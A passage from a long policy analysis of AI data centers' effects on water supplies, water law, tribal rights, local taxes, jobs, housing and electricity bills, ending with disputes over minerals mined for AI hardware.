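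Those who favor an alliance can reply that AI safety advocates are too few to win alone. The San Francisco protest was about eight times the size of earlier ones in the United States but still drew far fewer people than many zoning fights. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the advocates should have built a broad coalition before sounding the alarm. The public anger extends beyond one party. An organizer in Howell Township described a crowd of goths and "grandmas with walkers", and the Republican senator Josh Hawley said the moratorium's sponsors were getting at a "real concern". But the bill is more partisan than the anger, since no Republican had joined the House version by the end of August.

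Early attempts at cooperation haven't gone very well. After a joint protest in Britain, one programmer who fears extinction from AI complained that most speeches were "frankly dumb" and generically hostile to big tech. In a North Carolina primary, a political fund led by a prominent AI safety advocate backed Rep. Valerie Foushee against a challenger whom Sanders had endorsed. Brian Merchant, who writes about AI and labor, told Understanding AI that Sanders's talk of existential risk alienates some people on the labor left.

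Safety advocates have a reason to support a halt because the bill requires federal review of AI products, and they can do so without repeating environmental claims they think are false. Their bigger risk is that Congress offers strict rules on electricity bills, water and pollution in return for ending the halt. Many of their allies would have good reason to accept, and safety advocates are too few to resist such a deal alone.

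## How much water data centers take, and from whom

Data centers take a very small share of the country's water, which supports critics who say the moratorium campaign exaggerates the industry's water use. But each data center draws on a particular utility or river, and a site with a modest yearly total can need more water on a hot day than the local system can deliver.

### National totals

Han and colleagues collected company figures for water used on site in 2024. Five technology companies that run about 86% of US hyperscale computing withdrew about 10.8 billion gallons for their US data centers. Seven companies that rent out data center space, and make up only 22% of that part of the industry, withdrew another 3.2 billion. If the other companies in each group used water at the same rates, US data centers withdrew about 27 billion gallons in total and consumed about 21 billion of that.

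Generating electricity for data centers takes much more water than they use on site. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that in 2023 data centers consumed about 17 billion gallons on site, while the power plants supplying them consumed about 211 billion. The power plant figure is much less certain, partly because it depends on how much of the evaporation from hydropower reservoirs analysts attribute to electricity. An estimate for 2018, cited by Akinade and colleagues, put on-site and power plant water together at about 136 billion gallons. Most power plants don't use drinking water, so they rarely compete with households, though they can leave less water for farms and fish. None of these figures includes mines or chip factories.

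Han and colleagues project that data centers will withdraw 80 to 150 billion gallons of water in 2030 if they keep using it at 2024 rates. That would be 0.6–1.1% of what US public water systems withdraw, and about 0.1% of all US withdrawals. Data centers' share of the water consumed by public systems' customers would be about six times larger, at 4–7%, because data centers evaporate about 75% of the water they take, while other customers consume about 12%. The forecast may be too high, since newer AI racks tolerate warmer coolant, and rapid efficiency gains could halve it.

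### A 100-megawatt data center

A data center's servers that can draw 100 megawatts and average 80% of that use about 701 million kilowatt-hours a year. If cooling consumes 1 liter of water per kilowatt-hour, the site consumes about 185 million gallons a year, or half a million a day. Many sites use less. The large technology companies in Han and colleagues' data averaged 0.55 liters per kilowatt-hour, with individual companies ranging from 0.06 to 1.36.

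Farmers measure water in acre-feet. An acre-foot, enough to cover an acre a foot deep, is about 326,000 gallons, so the data center would consume about 570 acre-feet a year. US farms apply roughly 1.5 acre-feet a year to an average irrigated acre, so the same water would irrigate about 380 acres, or three of the large circular fields common on the Great Plains. In the desert, where an acre of alfalfa can take 6 acre-feet, it would irrigate fewer than 100 acres. The comparison slightly understates the data center's relative consumption, because some irrigation water soaks back into the ground.

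Crop irrigation accounts for about 43% of US water withdrawals, so replacing farms with data centers would often save water. But a farm usually draws from a river, canal or well, while nearly all large data centers buy treated water from a public system.

### The hottest day of the year

A utility has to build its pipes and treatment plant for the day of highest demand. A data center with evaporative cooling towers uses at least 2.2 times as much water on its peak day as on an average one. The 100-megawatt site has to withdraw about 680,000 gallons a day to consume half a million, and it would need about 1.5 million on the hottest day. Han and colleagues give a range of 0.5 to 2.5 million gallons for a site of this size, and possibly more than 5 million in a hot climate.

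Many utilities don't have that much to spare. The Environmental Protection Agency's latest national survey of spare treatment capacity dates from 2006, but Han and colleagues think little has changed.

| People the system serves | Average spare capacity, gallons a day |
|---|---|
| 3,301–10,000 | 680,000 |
| 10,001–50,000 | 840,000 |
| 50,001–100,000 | 2.48 million |
| 100,001–500,000 | 3.86 million |
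| Over 500,000 | 9.41 million |

A town of 30,000 with average spare water capacity could supply the site on an ordinary day but would fall short by more than 40% on the hottest day.

Cooling systems that save water over the year can make peak use higher relative to the average. A Microsoft data center in Wisconsin expects to use about 23,000 gallons on an average day, enough over a year to irrigate only about 17 acres. But it evaporates water only in hot weather, so it asked the local utility for 700,000 gallons a day, about 30 times its average. The utility has to reserve that full amount, so the objections are more reasonable than they seem from the yearly total.

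Akinade and colleagues estimated the water that ten US sites consume on their peak day as a share of the most that each host utility can deliver. The results ranged from 0.2% in Henderson, Nevada, which has a huge regional system, to 134% for Meta's campus in Lebanon, Indiana. A new supply for Lebanon's development district would lower that figure to about 25%, but the campus won't get its full allocation until 2031. The figures are rough because the researchers had to assume the size of the peak at several sites. They also count only the water that evaporates, although the utility has to deliver all the water a site withdraws. Lebanon's figure would be about 174% if it were based on withdrawals.

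The same method gives a figure of only about 2% for Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers, because three big utilities serve the region. The Potomac River has less spare capacity. In summer, when the river is lowest, data centers account for up to 12% of the Washington area's water consumption.

Google's data centers in The Dalles, Oregon, used about a quarter of the city's water in 2021, according to Fortune (2026), and about a third by 2024. One data center would hardly affect the Columbia River, which flows past the city, but the city's supply is limited. The city now wants to enlarge a reservoir in a national forest, which would need federal approval.

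Developers often pay for new pipes and treatment plants. One company has pledged up to $400 million for water systems near its Louisiana campuses. This protects other customers from the construction cost, but it doesn't always increase the water supply. According to a Virginia county's own records, raising a data center's allocation from 2 million to 8 million gallons a day "will impair economic and other development opportunities" in places that share the supply. Finding and developing a new source can take 20 years.

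### Newton County and eastern water law

Under riparian law, which most eastern states follow, people who own land beside a stream may make reasonable use of its water, and they share the loss in a shortage. Many of these states also require permits for large withdrawals, and Georgia's threshold is 100,000 gallons a day. A data center that buys city water needs neither riverside land nor its own withdrawal permit, because the utility already has one. The important decision is therefore usually the utility's decision whether to supply it.

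People in Newton County, Georgia, blame Meta's data center for muddy wells, heavy water use and rising water rates, but the evidence for each complaint is different.

The complaint about wells concerns construction rather than cooling. Beverly and Jeff Morris live about 1,000 feet from the site and rely on a private well. Their appliances began failing months after construction started in 2018, according to Tan's *Their water taps ran dry when Meta built next door*. They have spent $5,000 on the problem and can't afford a new well, which would cost $25,000. In 2026 they and three other families sued Meta and the local development authority, alleging that blasting, excavation and tree clearing had disturbed the aquifer and filled their wells with sediment. Meta told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that its own study found groundwater flowing away from the families' properties.

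The timing supports the families' claim but doesn't prove the cause. WSB-TV (2026) found one neighbor with muddy water and another across the street whose well was fine. The development authority didn't study the wells before construction, so nobody has a reliable baseline. The families have no obvious regulator to turn to, because neither the Environmental Protection Agency nor Georgia regulates private drinking wells.

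Estimates of the data center's water use differ by a factor of five. Tan reports about 500,000 gallons a day, and the head of the county's water and sewerage authority puts Meta's share at 10% of the county's use. WSB-TV later reported 102,000 gallons a day, or 2%. Both estimates imply that the county uses about 5 million gallons a day, so they differ only on Meta's use. That total probably covers only the authority's own customers, since the county's main treatment plant can produce 25 million gallons a day and also supplies neighboring communities. By either estimate, Meta's data center uses a small part of the plant's capacity.

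The mayor of Mansfield, a town in the county, expected water rates to rise 33% over two years, compared with a usual 2% a year. Blaming Meta for most of this increase would be unfair. Newton County's *One Water Resources Analysis* (2024), the utilities' plan, projects a possible supply deficit in 2035 and attributes the growth in demand to new residents and industry. A planned Rivian car factory alone could need 4.1 million gallons of drinking water a day if it gets no recycled water. But nine more companies had applied to build data centers in the county, some wanting as much as 6 million gallons a day, and the authority has much better reason to refuse those requests than to regret granting Meta's.

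Groundwater law has larger gaps elsewhere. In Texas, a landowner can generally pump groundwater even if a neighbor's well runs dry, unless a local groundwater district limits it. Arizona restricts pumping around its biggest cities but sets few limits in much of its rural area. A data center with its own wells in these places could get water without the utility's approval, though few have tried this.

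### The Stratos project and western water law

Most western states follow prior appropriation, under which the first person to put water to use has the senior right. In a shortage, senior users receive their full amount before junior users get any. A buyer of a Utah water right generally keeps its original date (Deseret News, 2026), so a data center can buy a farm's old right and get priority over a town with a newer one. But the state must approve the change of use, and it isn't supposed to allow one that harms other users, including junior ones.

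Kevin O'Leary, the investor behind Alberta's Wonder Valley, wants to use such a purchase to supply Stratos, a data center campus in Box Elder County, Utah. It would have 11 clusters of data centers and 7.5 gigawatts of power generation. A state authority approved the project area on April 24, 2026, according to the Utah Governor's Office's *FAQ on Stratos Project*, and the county commission approved it on May 4. The site lies in the basin of the shrinking Great Salt Lake. The head of Grow the Flow, a campaign to save the lake, told New Lines Magazine that fears about data centers' water use are largely overblown, but considers Stratos an exception.

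Bar H Ranch has a right to divert up to 1,712 acre-feet a year from a spring-fed stream for irrigation. The current application would convert that right to industrial use. Banta (2026), in *Kevin O’Leary again claims his data center project will send more water*, reports that the finished campus would divert about 1,215 acre-feet, return 229 and consume 987, about as much as farms apply to 660 average irrigated acres. O'Leary's company says the ranch consumes more than the campus would, and that a 2.5-mile pipeline would send extra water toward the lake. The company concedes that it doesn't know how much of the piped water would reach the lake.

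The dispute depends on how much water the ranch has consumed, which may be well below the 1,712 acre-feet it is allowed to divert. The lake could gain from the change if the ranch's crops consumed more than 987 acre-feet, but would lose if they consumed less. Utah's wildlife agency objects that the application appears to enlarge the water right. Earthjustice, a law firm representing environmental groups, argues that the change would turn a seasonal farm supply into a year-round industrial one.

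The forecast of 987 acre-feet also depends on cooling that uses very little water. If the full 7.5-gigawatt campus ran at 80% load, the forecast would work out to about 0.02 liters per kilowatt-hour. That is plausible only if dry cooling removes nearly all the heat from both the servers and any gas plants. The developer hasn't decided how to generate the power, so regulators can't yet check the forecast against a finished design.

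Opponents have had to object repeatedly. The developer withdrew its first application in May after thousands of protests, and Cabrera (2026) reports that the state engineer would not consider those protests. The developer later withdrew a second application. *New Utah law limits opposition to massive data center proposal* (Axios, 2026) reports that changes to state law could give a new application an advantage. People had filed more than 900 formal protests against the current application, at $15 each, by the December 1 deadline (*Protest period over Stratos Project water rights ends, so what happens next?*, The Salt Lake Tribune, 2026).

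The protests are a form of consultation, and their number doesn't determine the state engineer's decision. The engineer, Teresa Wilhelmsen, can consider whether water is available, whether the change would harm other users or the public welfare, and whether the project is feasible and the developer can afford it. Wilhelmsen will probably hold a hearing and may take up to 18 months to decide, after which either side can go to court.

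### Tribal water rights

Tribes can have older claims to water than farms or cities. In *Winters v. United States* (1908), settlers had diverted the Milk River upstream of the Fort Belknap reservation in Montana. The Supreme Court held that the agreement creating the reservation had also reserved enough water for its people to live and farm there, even though the text didn't mention water. These rights date from the reservation's creation or earlier. A tribe keeps them even if it doesn't use the water, while other western users can lose their rights by not using them.

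The water rights attached to a reservation could give a tribe strong grounds to object to a data center upstream, or water to offer one on its own land. The Quechan Tribe's rights to Colorado River water at Fort Yuma date from 1884, so they take priority over those of most other users. A data center on the reservation might be able to use some of that water if the tribal council agreed. The Muscogee (Creek) Nation has no comparable claim in Georgia because its reservation is in Oklahoma.

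Many tribes have a right to water that no court or settlement has yet measured. Measuring it can take decades, and meanwhile other people build farms and cities that depend on the same water. The Navajo Nation argued that its 1868 treaty obliged the federal government to assess its water needs and plan how to meet them. In *Arizona v. Navajo Nation* (2023), the Supreme Court accepted that the treaty reserved water but held, by five votes to four, that it didn't require the government to take active steps to secure that water.

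The decision left the Navajo Nation's water right intact but made it harder to use. A tribe that objects to a data center's water supply may have to pay for its own lawyers and hydrologists, and it will struggle to prove that the project is taking its water if nobody has determined how much it owns. The Supreme Court also hasn't ruled on whether *Winters* rights extend to groundwater, though a federal appeals court held in 2017 that they do.

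### Google in Chile and Uruguay

Google planned to cool a data center in Cerrillos, part of Chile's capital, Santiago, with groundwater. Its permit allowed it to pump up to 169 liters a second, or nearly 4 million gallons a day, in a region with a long drought. In 2024, an environmental court partly overturned the permit and wanted the review to consider how climate change would affect the aquifer. Google then said it would restart the permit process with an air-cooled design.

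Google originally planned to use 7.6 million liters (about 2 million gallons) of drinking water a day at its data center in Uruguay. The environment ministry released the figure only after a researcher went to court. In 2023, the country's worst drought in seven decades left Montevideo, the capital, with salty tap water, and protesters made the data center one of their targets. Google switched to air cooling there too.

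Opponents had no formal veto in either country, but they got Google to change the part of the project that threatened their water. A company can make this concession fairly easily, because air cooling raises its costs and electricity use but lets it keep the site. People who objected to the data center itself, or to its demand for power, gained much less.

### What companies have to disclose

The European Union requires larger data centers to report their water use and efficiency. California and Texas also have reporting rules, but no US federal law requires every data center to publish its water use. An Illinois bill to require quarterly reports from hyperscale sites failed in 2026. Some operators couldn't comply with such a law immediately. Sultana and Ahmed cite a 2024 industry survey in which only 41% of operators tracked their water use.

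The usual measure, water usage effectiveness, divides the water a site uses in a year by the electricity its computers use. It helps engineers compare cooling systems but is little help to a town trying to understand the effect on its supply. A company that doubles its computing and uses 50% more water will report a better score. The measure also counts a liter from a depleted aquifer the same as a liter of recycled wastewater, and a yearly average doesn't show how much water the site uses on hot days, which matter most to the utility. Han and colleagues want companies to report peak use as well, which would be the most useful addition for a town considering a project.

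Local governments have sometimes helped keep the figures secret. The city of The Dalles sued to stop a newspaper from obtaining Google's water records, arguing that they were a trade secret, and Google paid for the lawsuit. In Georgia, an environmental group got around the secrecy by using regional studies, which must include the water demand of large projects that need rezoning. One developer had asked for 9 million gallons a day.

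Even a utility may not know how much water a site is using, and it can't enforce a limit on a connection it has missed. E&E News' *Georgia residents seethe over 30M gallons of missing water* reports that officials in Fayetteville, Georgia, were investigating complaints of low water pressure when they found that a data center campus had taken nearly 30 million gallons without initially paying. The utility didn't know about one connection and hadn't linked the other to the company's account. Fayette County's *Facts about the QTS Fayetteville Data Center Campus Project* says that the company promptly paid the bill, that the campus uses less than 1% of the water the system produces, and that it doesn't affect residential pressure.

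### Reclaimed water and dry cooling

Data centers can cool with treated wastewater instead of drinking water. Amazon's cloud business does this at 24 data center locations, so it works at scale. Newton County's plan also recommends treated wastewater for industry. But the site has to be near a treatment plant with enough wastewater to spare, and someone has to pay for separate pipes and extra treatment. The developer of Tucson's Project Blue promised to use treated wastewater, but the city council still rejected the project.

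Using reclaimed water reduces demand on the drinking water system but can leave less water in rivers. Treatment plants often discharge into streams that farms, wildlife and other towns use. If a data center evaporates that water instead, those downstream lose it. This matters less on the coast, where the plant might otherwise discharge into the sea.

Dry cooling reduces on-site use much more. Georgia Water Planning reports that metro Atlanta developers have requested up to 9 million gallons a day for evaporative cooling, but typically only 5,000 to 50,000 for "closed-loop" systems, which presumably also use dry cooling.

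The extra electricity needed without evaporative cooling is harder to estimate. Evaporative cooling can save 25–35% in summer. Han and colleagues treat that as a share of the whole data center's electricity, while Akinade and colleagues apply it only to the power used for cooling, which would make the extra electricity much smaller. The percentage is certainly lower over a full year. In Nevada, a site that relied mainly on non-evaporative cooling used 6–10% more electricity for the same computing than another site run by the same company.

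At that rate, dry cooling would add roughly 50 to 80 gigawatt-hours a year to the 100-megawatt example, enough for about 5,000 to 7,500 average US homes. At the Berkeley laboratory's national average of about 4.5 liters per kilowatt-hour, power plants would consume another 60 to 90 million gallons to generate that electricity. Dry cooling would still save at least half of the 185 million gallons overall, and nearly all the drinking water the data center would otherwise take from the town. Solar or wind power would make the overall saving larger. But using more electricity can raise power bills and, if it comes from gas, increase pollution.

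For a small utility with little spare water, dry cooling is usually worth the extra electricity it uses. A large utility beside a big river has less reason to insist on it, especially if the grid is short of power. In a two-year federal trial, a hybrid cooling system cut a data center's on-site water use by about half without making it less energy efficient.

The hottest days remain difficult because water and electricity run short at the same time. A hybrid system that switches to evaporation on those days reduces demand on the grid but uses water when the utility can least spare it. Large tanks can cover a hot afternoon but not a month-long heatwave. Companies could also shift some computing from dry regions to wetter ones. Akinade and colleagues describe an algorithm that cut total water consumption by about 20% this way, at negligible cost. This only works for jobs that can move and for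 companies with spare capacity in a wetter region.

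## What host communities gain and lose

How much residents gain from a data center depends mainly on how local governments tax the site. Opponents often say that residents bear the burdens and receive little in return, which the evidence supports in some places and contradicts in others.

### Land and housing

Data centers take up very little of the country's farmland. The United States has about 880 million acres of farmland, so even a thousand campuses of 1,000 acres each would cover only about 0.1% of it. One such campus still replaces about two average farms, and the Stratos project in Utah covers 40,000 acres, according to The Regulatory Review. A farmer who sells to a developer may make a large profit. But farmers rent about 40% of US farmland, and a tenant loses the use of the land without receiving any of the sale price.

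Data centers compete with housing for land most fiercely near existing data center clusters. In Northern Virginia, the price of some rural land has risen from tens of thousands of dollars an acre to more than $3 million, according to *Big Tech Is Buying Up America's Land—and Home Builders Can't Compete*. At $3 million an acre, a builder putting four houses on an acre would spend $750,000 on land for each house.

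Newer projects tend to be built in places with fewer homes. Atlanta Agent Magazine's *Is the data center boom affecting residential real estate?* reports that the typical large data center in 2026 has 32 homes per square mile around it, down from 116 in 2017. These places also tend to be poorer and have fewer lawyers, so they are less likely to get good terms.

Construction can strain the housing supply even where land is plentiful. Thousands of workers from other states came to Abilene, Texas, to build OpenAI's Stargate campus. Zillow put the average rent there at $2,395 a month, $1,000 more than a year earlier.

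Studies haven't found that data centers lower nearby house prices on average, though homeowners often fear they will. Schar School's *Home Prices Are Higher When the House Is Near a Data Center* (2025) describes higher asking prices nearby, but this may only be because data centers and expensive suburbs are in the same parts of Virginia. Liu (2026), in *The Effect of Data Center Development on Local Housing Prices and Rents*, compared properties within 1.5 miles of a data center in Virginia or Texas with others 5 to 10 miles away and found an average effect on prices close to zero. The few houses within earshot could still have lost value without changing the average much.

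If a project fails, the land usually keeps its new zoning, so another developer can use it. That gave voters in Wilmington, Ohio, a practical reason to overturn four rezonings after the deal behind them had reportedly collapsed. A community loses much more if it has already spent money. Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, borrowed heavily and cleared dozens of homes for a $10 billion factory that Foxconn promised in 2017 but mostly did not build. Microsoft later bought much of the land for data centers, but a more remote site might not find another buyer.

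### Jobs

Developers' job forecasts often come from models that add jobs at suppliers and jobs supported by workers' spending to the jobs on site. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) explains that the totals can be much larger than the number of people a data center employs. They are also gross figures, so they include jobs the county might have gained anyway.

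Because developers tend to choose counties that are already growing, Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects*, by Dany Bahar and Greg Wright, compares places that got a data center with places where a developer announced one and then canceled it. It covers about 1,500 facilities and 52 canceled projects, and the small number of cancellations makes the estimates less certain. In the decade after a place's first large data center opened, employment in data processing rose by 56%. For a typical county, the results imply only about 100 to 200 extra jobs, and wages didn't change. Home prices rose by 2–5%, which helps owners and hurts renters and buyers. Four of the largest data center companies donate to Brookings, though the findings aren't especially favorable to them.

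Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*. They used old fiber-optic routes and 1980 college populations to separate the effect of data centers from the reasons companies chose a county. When a county's cumulative data center revenue grew about 2.7-fold, its total employment rose by 3.9% between 1995 and 2020. The estimate fell to 2.6% and was no longer statistically significant when they compared only counties in the same state. They have since changed their method and again find gains in total employment.

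Alvarez and colleagues find that a county's total wages and its number of tax returns both rose by 5.9%, so these counties probably had more earners rather than better-paid ones. That would explain why the two studies seem to disagree about wages.

Construction employs many more people than operation, and Alvarez and colleagues find that the effect on employment is strongest in the early years. The American Planning Association's *Data Centers and the Future of Economic Development* suggests that data centers, with their small permanent workforce, may suit places with a shrinking working-age population, which might struggle to staff a factory.

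### Loudoun County and Abilene

A host community can gain far more from taxes than from jobs. In Loudoun County, Virginia, data centers supplied 38% of general fund revenue in 2025, according to the county administrator quoted in Mary Scott Nabers' *Loudoun County proposes $4.7B budget for schools, infrastructure* (2025). UA Get Involved, a site that promotes data centers, says the county receives about $26 in tax for every $1 it spends on services to them.

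Most of Loudoun's advantage comes from taxing the computers as well as the buildings. The county charges $0.805 per $100 of real estate and $4.15 per $100 of data center equipment, according to Loudoun Coalition's *FY 2027 Budget Overview* (2026). Servers that the county values at $500 million bring in almost $21 million a year. Their value falls quickly as they age, so the revenue lasts only if companies keep replacing them. The county created a reserve in 2023 to guard against swings in this revenue. Blue Ridge Leader's *Hemstreet presents proposed budget for FY 2026* reports a proposed contribution of $47.7 million to the reserve.

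Other Virginia counties have gained too, though large revenues don't guarantee lower tax bills. Neighboring Prince William County expected $549.7 million from data centers in fiscal 2027, about 28% of its general fund tax revenue. Potomac Local (2026) reports that the average homeowner's tax would still have risen by about $181 under the first budget proposal, because home values had gone up. The county later adopted a lower rate.

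Taylor County, Texas, and its largest city, Abilene, agreed to waive 85% of their property tax on the Stargate campus. Texas allows such deals to last up to ten years. Officials could reasonably argue that the remaining 15% is more than they would ever collect from scrubland, but this justifies the waiver only if the company would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

State incentives often don't determine where the largest companies build data centers. Brookings reports that these incentives equal only about 2% of construction investment in counties with hyperscale sites, and that power, land and fiber determine where the companies build. But at that rate, a $10 billion campus with 200 permanent jobs would receive $200 million, or $1 million per job. Incentives may matter more to companies that rent out data center space, where they equal 62% of investment, but those sites create the fewest jobs.

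Thirty-eight states offer tax incentives for data centers. Virginia's sales tax exemption cost the state an estimated $1.6 billion in fiscal 2025, so taxpayers across Virginia subsidize an industry whose property taxes go mostly to a few counties.

### How one data center changes everyone's bill

Suppose a small utility spends $100 million a year on power plants and wires and sells a billion kilowatt-hours. It has to charge an average of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, before fuel, to cover that spending. A 100-megawatt data center adds about 700 million kilowatt-hours of sales. If serving it takes new equipment costing $35 million a year, the average falls to 7.9 cents, and everyone's bills can fall. If the equipment costs $100 million a year, the average rises to 11.8 cents. Customers do worse still if the utility buys the $35 million of equipment and the data center then closes, because the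 remaining customers have to cover the whole $135 million a year, at 13.5 cents per kilowatt-hour.

Until recently, data centers seem to have lowered electricity bills slightly. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, estimate that between 2015 and 2024, each 10% increase in a state's data center capacity cut household rates by about 0.4%. Two of the three work for EPRI, a research institute that utilities fund.

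To estimate how data centers affect electricity prices, Watten and colleagues used the length of the interstate highways planned for each state in 1947. Fiber-optic cables tend to follow those highways, and data centers follow the cables, but the 1947 plan shouldn't otherwise affect today's prices after controlling for population and economic output. The method is clever but imprecise. They calculate that data centers cut the average household's rates by 6% from 2019 to 2024, but their separate estimate for those years implies only about 3%. Simpler comparisons within states show almost no effect.

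They also warn that shortages could reverse the result, and this has probably happened in the Mid-Atlantic. PJM, the region's grid operator, holds auctions that pay power plants to be available in a future year. Every plant that wins gets the same price. A region that needs 100 plants might pay each of them $30, or $3,000 in total. If new demand requires one more plant and its owner wants $50, all 101 get $50, and the region pays $5,050, which is 68% more for 1% more capacity.

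PJM's independent monitor reran the grid operator's capacity auctions without the new large loads, most of which are data centers. In the auction for 2026–27, those loads increased the capacity purchased by 0.7% and the total cost by 82%, according to *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report by New Jersey's utility regulator. Without a price cap, they would have increased the cost by 278%. The auction price rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to $325 for 2028–29. Over the last four auctions, data centers accounted for nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges, according to *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (Howland, 2026).

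High prices ought to attract new power plants, but developers can't build them fast enough. A data center can open in two or three years, while a large gas plant may take five or more, partly because turbine makers have long backlogs.

Data centers explain only part of the increase. They made up 9% of PJM's wholesale power costs in the first part of 2026 (Howland, 2026, *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs*). Those costs had risen 46% to $56.7 billion, so even if the data centers' share were all new, it would account for less than a third of the rise. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air*, blame PJM more than data centers and estimate that errors in its planning model cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Poor auction design and rapid new demand can both be to blame, since a badly designed auction makes each new data center more expensive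 for everyone else.

Data centers could also raise household electricity costs in Texas. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models 371 announced projects that would draw 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. In its main case, household electricity costs from May to October rise by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about $16 a month for a home using 1,000 kilowatt-hours. Higher wholesale prices cause 68% of the increase, and new transmission lines cause the rest. Letting companies build gas plants beside the data centers cuts the increase to 0.92 cents, but neighbors would then live near a gas plant as well as a data center.

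### Tariffs for large customers

State regulators can protect other customers by putting data centers on a separate tariff, which sets the price of electricity and the conditions of service. These tariffs typically require long contracts, minimum payments and a deposit or exit fee. AEP Ohio's tariff requires new data centers above 25 megawatts to pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. If the same rule covered the $35 million of equipment in the small utility's case, other customers would pay about 10.5 cents instead of 13.5 after a closure, until the contract ended.

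Such a tariff also discourages speculative requests. AEP Ohio's queue of proposed data centers shrank by more than half after its tariff took effect, which makes the utility less likely to build equipment that nobody uses.

A utility's tariff has little effect on regional wholesale prices, which cause most of the increase in the Texas model. PJM's monitor therefore wants new data centers to bring their own generation or buy power separately through 15-year contracts, according to BTW Media. In November 2026, the monitor and state ratepayer advocates asked PJM to delay its December auction until it removed data centers from the demand forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

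### What the companies have promised

In March 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge*. They agreed to "build, bring, or buy" enough new power for their data centers, pay for the grid upgrades the centers need, and pay for the power and equipment whether or not they use them. They also promised to hire locally and to share backup power in emergencies where possible. By July the signatories included 23 Republican governors and 55 utilities, according to NOTUS's *Trump Expands His Ratepayer Pledge With Republican Governors, Utilities*.

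The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026) says the companies "guarantee" that data centers won't raise household electricity costs. But the pledge is voluntary and includes no penalties, no inspector and no method for calculating how much a data center has added to a bill, so a household whose bill rises can't use the pledge to hold anyone responsible.

Household electricity costs might rise even if a company kept its promises. In the Texas model, higher wholesale prices would still add about 0.46 cents per kilowatt-hour if data centers had gas plants beside them and paid for all the new transmission.

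Microsoft's Community-First plan, announced in January 2026, covers more of what towns care about. The company promised to pay electricity rates high enough to cover its costs, replenish more water than it uses, train local workers and stop asking for local property tax breaks. OpenAI has also promised to cover its own energy costs. Anthropic went further in February by offering to cover the price increases its demand causes where new generation isn't ready, though it would have to estimate those increases.

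Regulators can make the electricity commitments enforceable by writing them into a tariff, and a town can do the same for the hiring and water commitments through a community benefit agreement. Microsoft's tax promise is the easiest to enforce, because a town can refuse to grant a tax break. The pledge's most useful commitment may be to negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, since the resulting tariff would bind the company even if the pledge didn't.

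The promises haven't visibly won over voters. Opposition in Heatmap's polls kept rising after the companies signed, and nearly every local ballot measure in November went against data centers. A pledge might have swayed some council, but any effect was too small to change the trend.

### A balance for one county

Suppose a 100-megawatt data center replaces 100 acres of cropland in a county of 20,000 households. Assessors value the land and buildings at $1 billion and the depreciated equipment at another $1 billion. The tax figures are based on Loudoun's rates. The electricity figures are based on the Texas model and a home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month.

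| Entry | Estimate | Does it depend on local terms? |
|---|---|---|
| Property tax | $49.6 million a year, or $7.4 million after an 85% abatement | Yes, within state tax law |
| Public services for the site | About $1.9 million a year, at Loudoun's ratio | Slightly |
| Permanent jobs | 100–200 | Slightly |
| Construction jobs | Many more, for a few years | Partly, through local hiring rules |
| Lost farm rent | About $16,000 a year | Partly, through zoning |
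| Home prices | Up 2–5% | Slightly |
| Electricity bills, this site alone | About 25 cents per household from May to October | Mostly no; the state sets the tariff |
| Electricity bills, all 38.9 gigawatts | About $98 per household from May to October | No |
| Noise, traffic and water | No reliable price | Yes |
| Cleanup if the site closes | Unknown | Yes, if the county requires a deposit |

At Loudoun's rates, the tax comes to almost $2,500 per household a year, far more than the increase in electricity bills. The abatement reduces it to about $370, which still covers the measurable costs. But in the many states that exempt data center equipment from property tax, the same abatement would leave the county with $1.2 million, less than it spends on services for the site.

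Most of the increase in electricity bills comes from data centers elsewhere, so county residents would pay it even if the county refused this one. This gives the county a strong financial reason to accept a project on good tax terms. The reason is weaker for renters, who may get a higher rent instead of a lower tax bill, and for the family next to the cooling fans, who get no larger share of the tax revenue than anyone else.

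## Disputes over mining without consent

A county that hosts a data center can usually bargain over taxes and water because the developer needs its approval. People who live near a mine often have much less to bargain with. In the United States, many of the disputed deposits lie on federal land, where a tribe's refusal has no legal force. In eastern Congo and northern Myanmar, armed groups control the mines, and no recognized government can protect a village that objects.

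Campaigners sometimes present all such mines as part of AI's supply chain, but the connection varies a great deal.

| Mine | Product | Link to AI hardware | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubaya, Congo | Tantalum ore (coltan) | Strong | Server circuit boards use tantalum capacitors, and Rubaya produces about 15% of the world's coltan |
| Kachin State, Myanmar | Heavy rare earths | Partial | Some hard drives and cooling equipment use rare earth magnets, but so do electric cars and wind turbines |
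| Oak Flat, Arizona | Copper | Partial | Data centers need copper, but so does almost everything electrical, and production is years away |
| Thacker Pass, Nevada | Lithium | Weak | Backup batteries use lithium, but General Motors has rights to the first phase's output for its cars |
| Hermosa, Arizona | Zinc, manganese, lead and silver | Weak | The main markets are steel and batteries |

Even at Rubaya, investigators have traced the ore to electronics supply chains in general, which is easier than tracing it to a particular company's AI servers.

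### The 54% figure

People who argue that mining threatens Indigenous peoples often cite a finding that 54% of mining projects for the energy transition are on or near Indigenous lands. Owen, Kemp and colleagues (2022) reported it in *Energy transition minerals and their intersection with land-connected peoples*. They compared the locations of 5,097 projects, covering some 30 minerals, with a global map of Indigenous lands.

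The sample includes deposits that nobody has started to mine and counts small deposits the same as giant ones, so the figure is a share of projects rather than of the metal that reaches factories. It also includes some projects outside the mapped lands, so it overstates the share on Indigenous land. The choice of distance can change such a figure a lot. A 2021 analysis by the investment research firm MSCI put 89% of US copper reserves and resources within 35 miles of a reservation, but a circle of that radius covers about 3,800 square miles.

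The map may also miss some conflicts. It shows land that Indigenous peoples manage or have rights to, so it can leave out places they lost long ago but still use. Company databases are also likely to miss informal mines like those in Kachin.

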